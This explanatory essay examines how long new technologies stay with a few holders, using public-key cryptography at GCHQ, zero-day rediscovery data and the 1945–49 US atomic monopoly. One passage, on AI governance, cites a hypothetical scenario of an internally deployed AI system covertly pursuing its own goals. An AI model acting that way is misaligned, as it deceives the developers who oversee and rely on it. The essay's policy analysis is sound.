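# The danger interval between a technology's development and public access, and early monopoly as a governance concern

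## What is meant by the period before public access?

The period before public access is the time when a new technology already works but only a few people, firms or states know about it or can use it. Those few may gain money, military strength or influence that others cannot match, and everyone else may have no chance to prepare, object or even find out. "Danger interval" is not an established term for this period, and it assumes that the delay is dangerous. The evidence leaves that open, because some of the delay may protect people. "Exclusive period" is more neutral, and "holder" can mean whoever has the technology during that time, whether a person, a firm, a profession or a state.

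Worries about early monopoly are often about an "elite", which here means only the holders of the technology. The term includes a junior civil servant who makes a secret discovery, but not a billionaire who has never heard of it.

Writers on technology policy use various terms for roughly the same idea. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a "critical period" between the first discovery of a dangerous AI capability and its spread to malicious actors, which they want governments to use to build defences. Others write of "adaptation", the adjustments a society makes before a capability becomes common. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) notes that a few actors may dominate a technology when it first appears, because it has barely begun to spread, and that the United States may be able to extend such a monopoly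 but cannot keep it indefinitely.

These phrases cover slightly different periods. A critical period ends when the wrong people get the capability, which can happen before the public gets it, for instance through theft. Pilz and colleagues also start the period at different points, counting from the capability's discovery in one passage and from the developer's disclosure of it in their conclusion. Discovery and disclosure can be years apart, so it helps to date them separately.

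### Three clocks

Three intervals begin when a technology first works. The disclosure lag lasts until outsiders learn that the technology exists, the access lag until the public can use it, and the replication lag until a rival can produce it independently.

The disclosure, replication and access lags can end in any order. If a company announces a product as soon as it is developed but refuses to sell it, the disclosure lag is near zero while the access lag continues. A rival that independently develops the same technology ends the replication lag and the monopoly. If the rival also keeps it secret, the exclusive period continues because only a few parties have the technology.

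### Public-key cryptography on the three clocks

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to carry from one to the other. Public-key cryptography removed that need. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh explains it with padlocks. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office, anyone can snap one shut on a box addressed to him, and only Bob has the key that opens it.

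Employees of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, were the first to work out how to communicate securely without a shared secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled that the armed forces struggled to handle huge quantities of key material in the 1960s, and that everyone, himself included, thought doing without a shared secret was plainly impossible. A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It described a listener who adds noise to the telephone line to mask the speaker's voice and then subtracts it, which he can do because he made the noise.

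Ellis proved the idea in January 1970, using three enormous tables of random numbers, all of them public. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and openly sends the result. The sender uses that result and the message to look up an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. The recipient then uses this entry and the secret number to look up the message in the third table. An interceptor who has all three tables still cannot read the message without the secret number. No one could build tables that large, so Ellis had shown that such a system could exist but did not have a working one.

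Clifford Cocks supplied the working method in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ from an unfinished doctorate in number theory. The recipe in Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, is short enough to try with toy numbers:

- The recipient picks two primes, say 3 and 5, and openly sends their product, 15.
- To send the number 7, the sender raises 7 to the 15th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 15, which is 13.
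- The recipient, who knows the two primes, works out two exponents from them (3 and 1 in this case). 13 to the power 3 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 13 to the power 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
- Only one number below 15 fits both remainders, and it is 7.

Factoring 15 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover primes hundreds of digits long from their product on an ordinary computer. Cocks estimated that an interceptor's work grows roughly as the fourth root of the product, while the correspondents' work grows only as a small power of the product's logarithm.

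A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, added a second approach in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) and later simplified it. In the simpler version, both parties know a base number and a modulus. Each party raises the base to its own private power, sends the result, and then raises the number it receives to that same private power. Both end up with the same number, which they can use as a key and which an eavesdropper cannot easily compute.

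Outsiders then reinvented all of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea at a conference in June 1976 and published the key exchange that November in *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976). At MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described a close variant of Cocks's method in an April 1977 memo, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*. Their method is known as RSA, after their initials. Ellis considered the differences between it and Cocks's method superficial.

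| What outsiders had to match, learn or use | Start, inside GCHQ | Stop, outside | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption without a shared secret, in principle | Ellis, January 1970 | Conference paper, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| The method based on primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest and colleagues, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The simplified key exchange | Williamson's write-up, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months on paper |
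| The fact that GCHQ had a working method | Cocks, November 1973 | GCHQ's release, December 1997 | 24 years |
| Everyday use by the public | Cocks, November 1973 | Mid-1990s, very roughly | About 20 years |

The second row is probably the fairest measure of how long Britain had a working technology to itself, since nobody can use a technology that has only been proved possible. The third row understates the lead because, according to Ellis, Williamson had thought of the scheme long before he wrote it up.

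The British dates come from GCHQ's own papers, which the agency released long after the event and which make it look good. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says only that GCHQ "claimed" the independent discovery. But the press article *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported that Diffie, who had the most to lose, was about to accept the claim publicly.

The secret also partly leaked during the 24 years before disclosure. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, GCHQ told allied intelligence services about Cocks's method early on, and rumours circulated among academics for years. Diffie met Ellis in 1982, and The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did" but revealed nothing else. The public release came in December 1997, after Ellis's death. On 16 December, Blaze (1997), in *secret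 history of the development of PK crypto*, directed a cryptography mailing list to Ellis's account on a government website. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, released facsimiles of the original 1970 papers while he was GCHQ's director, remarking that 46 years seemed a long enough wait.

The access lag is the least certain figure in the table. It rests on Cocks's recollection, in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), that perhaps twenty years after the discovery he was shocked to hear strangers on a train discussing public keys. Part of the delay arose because GCHQ looked hard at building the system and concluded, correctly in Cocks's view, that it was too demanding for the computers of the day. Official resistance may explain some of the rest. The Irish Times describes a full-scale campaign by the US National Security Agency to hold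 back the technology that grew out of Diffie's work, though the article is imprecise about dates and puts his discovery in 1977.

So GCHQ did very little with its invention, and was not even sure that it worked. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, the write-up of his simplified scheme, Williamson (1976) admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove that it was secure. He also guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British missed what they had because military users do not face the problems of business and private life. He is right about digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman were looking for from the start and which, by his account, never occurred to the British. But he also claims that GCHQ did not see its invention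 as an answer to the problem of managing keys, which is hard to reconcile with Ellis and Cocks, who both give the cost of managing keys as the reason for the work.

### Secret, withheld or unaffordable

Exclusivity comes in three kinds. The first is secrecy, as in GCHQ's early years with public-key cryptography. Cryptographers have a professional reason for secrecy, because, as Ellis wrote, most scientists gain by publishing, whereas a cipher is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist, the agency also wanted to hide how closely it worked with its American counterpart.

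In the second kind, everyone knows the technology exists but the holder declines to share it, as with the atomic bomb after August 1945 or AI models that companies use but do not release. Internal deployment is an AI company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. Restricted release means giving a product to chosen users while the public waits. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, are public.

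Usage of the term "internal deployment" varies. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve it for systems that only the developing organisation can use. They expect a growing number of advanced systems to fit that description, some for as long as they are in use, because a company that keeps its best system to itself can use it to speed up its own research. A company may also keep secret a model it uses every day, in which case the period before public access is also a period before disclosure.

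The third kind is a technology that anyone may buy but few can afford. RSA entered this phase when its inventors published it, since anyone could read the method but running it at a useful speed took special hardware. Pilz and colleagues report that training an AI image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These are old models, and the second comparison rests on a vendor's claim, but it is clear enough that the price of a fixed capability falls and more people can reach it. The same savings let the biggest spenders train something better, so a company can lose its exclusive hold on one capability while it gains another. Each exclusive period therefore applies to a particular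 capability, and the same holder can have several in succession.

A remedy for one kind of barrier to access may do nothing about the others. Publishing a secret does not help people who cannot pay for the equipment, and cutting the price does not help people whom the technology's holder refuses to serve.

### Two opposite dangers

One danger is that whoever holds the technology may abuse or mishandle it. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could happen with advanced AI. A company might use a system for its own research without noticing that the system is covertly pursuing its own goals, or it might build up economic and political power unseen, enough to disrupt democratic institutions. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about what companies run internally. Pilz and colleagues warn of a more ordinary kind of mishandling,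 in which a developer fails to spot a dangerous capability in its own model until many people are using it.

The British case shows no sign of abuse, and the secrecy seems to have done little harm. Had GCHQ published Cocks's note at once, the public would have had the method about three years earlier, when few people owned a computer that could run it. But GCHQ did nothing to limit the delay, which ended because academics happened to be working on the same problem. Without them, the secret might have lasted until 1997 or beyond.

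The other danger is that wide access gives the technology to people who want to do harm. Hannigan welcomed encryption's change from a tool of rival superpowers into a protection for individuals, but in the same speech he said terrorists and criminals were using it to hide. He ran an agency whose job includes reading other people's messages, so he had a stake in the argument, although he said he wanted neither a ban nor mandatory back doors. Pilz and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in fields where attack is easier than defence, such as biotechnology. They are particularly worried about publishing a model's parameters, because nobody can reverse the release.

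Shortening the exclusive period tends to ease the first danger and worsen the second. The three clocks loosen that trade-off somewhat, because a holder can disclose that a technology exists, and take questions about it, without handing it over. But disclosure may also shorten the replication lag, even if the holder reveals nothing about the method, because more people will try to do something once they know it can be done. Ellis remembered that before 1970 nobody had any incentive to look for something that seemed so clearly impossible.

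## How long does a breakthrough stay with a few, and what ends that?

Rival firms usually learn how a new product works within about a year. Rival states have matched major weapons and space technologies from a few weeks to several years after the leader. Countries have taken 45 years on average to start using new inventions. The figures differ so much partly because they measure different intervals.

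### What the figures time

The economist Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms for a 1985 study. On average, a firm's rivals learned of its decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. These figures cover only rivals, and the public may have learned later. The 12 to 18 months start at the decision, so competitors will often know about a two-year project before it produces anything that works. The data also came from the firms themselves, which may not notice every leak.

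A rival that knows how a product works may still need years to build on that knowledge. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to follow ideas through the US economy. The most common delay before one firm cites another's science is 3.3 years, and for technology it is 4.8 years. Secrecy cannot explain these delays, since nobody can cite a paper before it appears. They measure how long people take to find and use an idea, so they are closer to a replication lag, although citing a result does not prove that anyone could reproduce it.

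In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a table of strategic technology races between states. The runner-up typically finished a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union, and a person into space less than a month after it. These replication lags depend heavily on which achievement counts as the finish. Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961 did not reach orbit, and no American orbited the Earth until February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

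Both superpowers were building rockets when one of them reached space first, so the lag between them is the gap between two parallel projects. A country that starts later takes far longer. China first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin. The lag between the best closed AI models and open-weight ones is also a gap between competitors working at the same time.

The 45-year figure comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Its method relies on a technology's use growing along a similar curve in most places. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends the method to 25 technologies and separates two ways that countries' curves can differ. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and this delay is the adoption lag. A lower curve means people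 use the technology less once it has arrived.

An adoption lag is an access lag for a whole country. It tells us very little about monopoly, because a technology can spread through a dozen rich countries while a poor one waits. The lag also ends when a country begins to use the technology, which may be long before most of its people can.

Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster, so 45 years is probably too high an estimate for anything invented today. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converge by about 4% a year for a typical technology, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But the ranking of countries hardly changes from one technology to the next, so the same people usually wait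 longest.

### How outsiders catch up

Sometimes outsiders make the discovery themselves, as academic cryptographers did with GCHQ's public-key methods. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that inventions appear once the knowledge they depend on exists, more or less regardless of who is working on the problem.

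Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers gave up once they saw that somebody had beaten them. If he was right, keeping a discovery secret leaves competitors working on it when publication would have led them to stop. Diffie and Hellman didn't know that GCHQ already had what they were looking for, so they carried on and found it.

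Lists like these are weak evidence about how long a given secret will last. Whether two discoveries count as the same is a matter of judgement (Cocks's method and RSA differ slightly), and the lists leave out discoveries that only one person ever made, so they can't be used to work out how often discoveries are duplicated.

People also leak secrets. Soviet spies did so inside the American bomb project, but most leaks are friendlier. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) describes how engineers ask other specialists for know-how that their own firm lacks. Much of it is too specialised to have been published, and developing it again is slow and expensive. Those most likely to know the answer often work for direct competitors.

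Outsiders may need much less than the full secret, because a hint that something is possible gives them a reason to look for it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports that a hint that a flaw exists in a particular piece of code can be enough for an experienced specialist to find it. Many specialists therefore avoid discussing where they have been looking, even hypothetically. The report also describes how, once somebody publishes one flaw, many others start searching the same part of the code.

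### What slows them down

A lack of materials can hold rivals back for years after the idea is known. An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes an industrial plant, so knowledge of the physics spread much more widely than the bomb itself. Heavy computing requirements can have a similar effect, as they did for early users of RSA who lacked fast hardware.

Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up on the job and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designing a bomb takes judgement that people learn from experienced colleagues and from testing. If a generation of designers retired without building or testing anything, the skill might fade, and the world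 would in some sense uninvent the weapon.

One of their arguments is that most countries that built bombs after 1945 took longer than the Manhattan Project had, even though they knew a bomb could work and had some idea of how. This suggests that a hint and some published physics are not enough. But most of the later programmes had less money and less industry behind them, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from missing skills. Several of them succeeded anyway, so the need for tacit knowledge seems to have prolonged the first holders' monopoly without making it permanent.

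Tacit knowledge also stops protecting a secret once the people who have it leave or talk. The engineers von Hippel studied were trading this kind of unwritten know-how.

### The best-measured case: secret software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, so nobody has fixed it. Someone who finds one can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break into a computer. The finder then has a small monopoly, which ends when others discover the flaw and make it public.

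Zero-days are easier to study than inventions because there are thousands of them, many with exact dates, and because researchers can count the ones that nobody else found. Exploiting them also takes no rare materials, and half of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's data took 22 days or less to write once somebody had found the flaw. So a zero-day stays exclusive mostly because nobody else has found it.

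Ablon and Bogart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, got access to the private collection of a group that finds flaws and builds exploits. It held 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. By March 2016:

- others had found and published the flaws behind 75 of them
- 79 were still secret, 13 of them in products that nobody maintains, so no repair will ever come
- 21 no longer worked on current versions, because the software's makers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw
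- the group itself had published 8
- the status of the other 24 was uncertain

Ablon and Bogart estimated lifespans from the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were clearly either secret or public. Half of the flaws became public within 5.07 years. A quarter stayed secret for less than 1.51 years, and another quarter for more than 9.53. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.39 to 8.84. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart extrapolated part of that average by assuming that a flaw runs the same risk of discovery every year, which fitted their data well.

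None of the features tested, such as the type of flaw or the operating system, was a statistically significant predictor of a long life. Among exploits that the group had bought from outsiders, the seven that became public lasted only about 1.4 years on average. That is a very small sample, but a shorter life would make sense because the seller also knows the secret.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated how quickly others discover a holder's flaws. They imagined a holder who checks the stockpile at regular intervals and throws out everything that has become public. The median loss was 0.87% of the stockpile with checks every 90 days, 5.76% with yearly checks, and 40% with a single check after 14 years. All three figures come from the same data, so a rediscovery rate means little without its time interval.

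Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reached a higher figure using a different method. They collected 2,679 reports of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and calculated the share of flaws that at least two separate parties had reported. The share was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% (2 flaws out of 57) for OpenSSL.

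The OpenSSL figure is probably too low, because OpenSSL's records can miss simultaneous discoveries. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL for a little over two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. The records credit only the Google researcher, so the data don't count Heartbleed as a simultaneous discovery, although it is one of the best-known cases.

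Many accounts still give the range from the paper's first version, released in July 2017. Naked Security, a computer security news site, reported that version's rediscovery rate as 15 to 20% within a year, based on more than 4,300 flaws. Herr and colleagues lowered the figures in October 2017 after finding that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from Google's automatic testing system or from the same person. They also dropped a claim that rediscovery of flaws the US government keeps secret might explain up to one-third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That claim relied on an estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency (NSA) holds.

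### Why the two studies disagree

The collections contain different flaws. The exploit builders kept flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, and about 60% of these were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues counted every serious report about a few open-source programs, whoever sent it. Flaws that are easy to find are rediscovered more often, and spies presumably prefer ones that are hard to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe category had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, against 28.1% for the next one down.

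The two studies also count different events. Ablon and Bogart count cases where an outsider finds a flaw that one particular group already has. *Taking Stock* counts cases where any two parties find the same flaw, including Google's own testing tool and a volunteer. Searchers with similar tools tend to find similar flaws, while the exploit builders may have used methods that the public flaw hunters did not.

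The time windows also differ. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only between the first report and the repair, because nobody has much reason to report a flaw after it is repaired. Some open-source projects may repair a flaw within a week, which leaves hardly any time for a duplicate report. This short window biases Herr and colleagues' rate downwards, so it cannot explain why their rate is higher than Ablon and Bogart's.

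I lean towards the lower figure for a spy agency's best flaws and the higher one for an ordinary flaw in a popular phone, but neither study sampled a spy agency's collection. The closest thing to direct evidence is a leak of NSA tools. Others had already found one of five serious flaws in it, a rate of 20%, though Herr and colleagues warn that nobody knows how typical the five were.

### The chance that a secret is still exclusive

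We can estimate how long a secret will last from these rates. If p is the chance that somebody else finds it in a given year, and p stays the same every year, the chance that it survives t years is (1 − p)^t.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Origin of the figure | Still exclusive after 5 years | After 10 years | Half are gone after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart's median for yearly checks | 75% | 56% | 11.8 years |
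| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 51% | 26% | 5.1 years |
| 13.5% | Rate that matches Ablon and Bogart's average life of 6.9 years | 48% | 23% | 4.8 years |
| 20% | Top of the range in the first version of *Taking Stock* | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

The first row doesn't match the data behind it. At 5.76% a year, about a quarter of the flaws would be public after five years, but in Ablon and Bogart's lifespan sample about half were. One reason is that 5.76% is a median across years, and compounding medians doesn't give a reliable total. For example, compounding the quarterly median of 0.87% over four quarters gives only 3.4%. Another reason is that the stockpile calculation included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that had vanished when the code changed, which the lifespan sample left out. A rate of 13.5% a year fits the lifespan sample better, and the right figure for a whole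 stockpile is probably between 5.76% and 13.5%.

The 12.7% row needs even more caution. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. If the first month's pace had continued, well over half would have had one by the end of the year. Either repairs cut the counting short, or people quickly find the easy flaws and leave the hard ones. If the second explanation is right, a secret that has already lasted a few years is more likely to stay secret than the formula implies.

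All four rows leave out secret rediscovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry about adversaries who find the same flaw and keep quiet. Ablon and Bogart thought the rate of secret rediscovery could be higher than their figure, because groups that keep flaws secret look for similar things, or lower, because a group with a few good flaws in one product has little reason to look for more. A holder can therefore believe it is the only one with a secret long after a second party has found it.

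Holders can also lose a capability when a software update happens to remove the flaw it relies on, even if no one has discovered that flaw. In a separate cost estimate, RAND found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working costs roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years, or about $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year.

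The rate p also depends on how many people are looking. Suppose each rival independently has a 1% chance per year of finding a particular flaw. With six rivals, the chance that at least one finds it in a given year is about 6%. With twenty, it is about 18%. Real searchers are not independent, since they share tools and follow one another's work, but the example shows that adding rivals can make a secret much less safe even if no single rival gets better at searching.

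AI tools that search code for flaws could raise p both by adding searchers and by improving them. Doubling the 13.5% rate would cut the chance of five years' exclusivity from 48% to 21%. Neither dataset can show whether AI tools have raised p, because Ablon and Bogart's ends in March 2016 and Herr and colleagues' in 2017. Herr and colleagues argued that as older automatic testing tools become more widely available, attackers become more likely to use them too. That reasoning depends on rivals having similar tools. If only a few organisations have the best ones, they may find flaws that nobody else can, and those flaws could stay exclusive for longer than the 2017 figures suggest.

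## What did four years as the only atomic power give the United States?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. For the four years and six weeks in between, the United States alone had the most destructive weapon ever made. If a short monopoly can give its holder lasting power, the effect should be visible in this case.

The monopoly gave the United States little. Historians still argue over how much the two bombs dropped on Japan contributed to its surrender, but after the surrender the United States won no clear concession with the weapon. It also failed to reach an agreement on giving the weapon up. Five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

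### Who knew before Hiroshima

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Harry Truman got his first full briefing in late April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American work by 1942, so Stalin knew about it roughly three years before Truman did.

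*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Neither leader agreed.

The public learned of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, when an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, three weeks after the first test. Six days later the US Army released the Smyth Report, an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained the physics of fission and the industrial routes to enriched uranium and plutonium, but left out how to set off a plutonium bomb. *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) summarizes the report's message as saying that the bomb was a force for good in American hands. The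 report also helped the Soviets, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) lists it among the sources of help that American analysts ignored when they estimated Soviet progress.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, then asked a committee of scientists which other facts to release. Its members doubted that concealing scientific information could help national security in the long term, according to *Security Classification of Information*. Congress nevertheless chose secrecy. According to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013), Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill began as roughly what the scientists wanted, with civilian control and much less secrecy. In February 1946 Groves leaked the story of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. He was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the scare badly hurt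 the campaign against secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed in August created a new category of secret, "restricted data", with a maximum penalty of death for betraying it.

The act made no exception for Britain, which had started the first serious bomb programme before merging its work into the American one. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to keep cooperating after the war, but hardly anyone in Congress knew that, and McMahon later said he would have written the act differently if he had known. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. It also feared the Soviet Union and wanted standing in Washington, but the act, which was meant to protect the American monopoly, probably helped to create a third nuclear power.

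### How many bombs there were

| End of year | Official total | Combined yield (megatons of TNT) | Gartner's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The higher ones come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics. That table counts only strategic weapons, which cannot outnumber the whole stockpile, so the two series contradict each other. The official series is safer to use because the department had the records.

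Even the official figures overstate how ready the arsenal was. According to a reply under *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)* (2012), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog, the United States had no assembled weapons through 1947, only fissile material and other parts. The historian David Rosenberg found that assembling one bomb took 39 people more than two days, and that through 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry one. Each carried a single bomb. Production was slow partly because the wartime plants and laboratories had run down in the year after the war.

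American planners built their strategy for a war with the Soviet Union around an atomic air offensive. The historian Holloway reports that a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had fewer than seventy bombs at the end of 1948.

Few Americans knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others could answer. Voters therefore could not judge whether their government was relying on a weapon it had very few of.

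### The offer to give the monopoly up

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspection alone could not stop countries from building bombs, because inspectors would have to catch any country that secretly diverted uranium from a lawful plant. They proposed that a United Nations authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a country would then be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose.

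The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would have a head start if the scheme collapsed. National power stations would have received material "denatured" to make it useless for bombs, although no treatment can do that.

Truman had appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate at the UN. Baruch changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with his own plan.

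| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | UN authority owns uranium and dangerous plants, and inspects the rest | Full inspection, starting with a survey of Soviet resources; private firms may mine and refine | No international inspection of the American kind; a UN committee under the Security Council watches over the treaty |
| Punishment | No automatic penalty | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Each state punishes its own violators, and the veto stays |
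| End of the US arsenal | In stages, once the authority exists | Only after proof that the Soviet Union is not building a bomb | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Each side wanted the other to go first. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union reveal its resources before the United States gave up much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could then have walked away with little loss. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the only nuclear power and then relied on Stalin to monitor his own compliance.

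Stalin had several reasons to refuse the American plan. Accepting would have meant giving up a weapon that his rival already had and was still making. The United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. Inspection would also have opened a closed society to foreigners, which Wellerstein thinks Stalin would have rejected under any plan. He was also already building a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. A few days later, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

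Accounts differ on whether a softer offer could have succeeded. Oppenheimer thought that Baruch's changes had wrecked the plan. Wellerstein is kinder to Baruch, because later treaties ran into the same questions about violations and inspection that Baruch had raised. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks would have failed for several reasons at once, and that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Their judgement about the Soviet government is less certain because historians have had much less material from Moscow.

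### The arguments for striking first

The prospect of a Soviet bomb led some to argue that the West should use or threaten force while only the United States had atomic weapons. Groves argued in a memorandum of January 1946 that a wholly realistic United States would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to use the threat of war to force Moscow into international control. He expected the Soviet leaders to give way, and thought that a war before they had the bomb would be less terrible than one after. In April 1948 Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador that the Soviets should leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed.

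According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war was also widespread in the US military, but officers tended to be cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never striking first.

The United States also had good practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. It had sent most of its soldiers home, and an attack could not have defeated the Soviet Union, so the Red Army might have responded by occupying western Europe. American bombers would not have known where to find their targets. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States had no agents on the ground in the Soviet Union, whose nuclear plants were deep inland and controlled by the security police. American leaders also believed it would be years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the CIA thought a Soviet attack on the West unlikely.

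The strongest argument against striking was that an attack would certainly kill a great many people to prevent a war that might never happen. The war never came, though nobody could have known that in 1948, and later crises came close to starting one. The political scientist George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), still finds the American restraint surprising enough to need explaining.

Calls for preventive war grew louder in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. NSC-68, a secret policy paper from that April, rejected preventive war partly because bombing alone might not make Moscow surrender, and partly because many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

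### Did the bomb win any arguments?

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had hoped that the bomb would help him in negotiations with the Soviets. Within months he found that it was not helping, so by December 1945 he supported international control.

The hardest test of the monopoly came in June 1948, when Soviet forces closed the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Britain, but none of them had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb. American and British aircraft supplied the city until Stalin reopened the routes in May 1949. The monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade, and the airlift is enough to explain why he ended it. He never ordered his forces to shoot down the supply planes. The reason may have been fear of the bomb, fear of an ordinary war with the United States,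 or both, and we can't tell which from this case alone.

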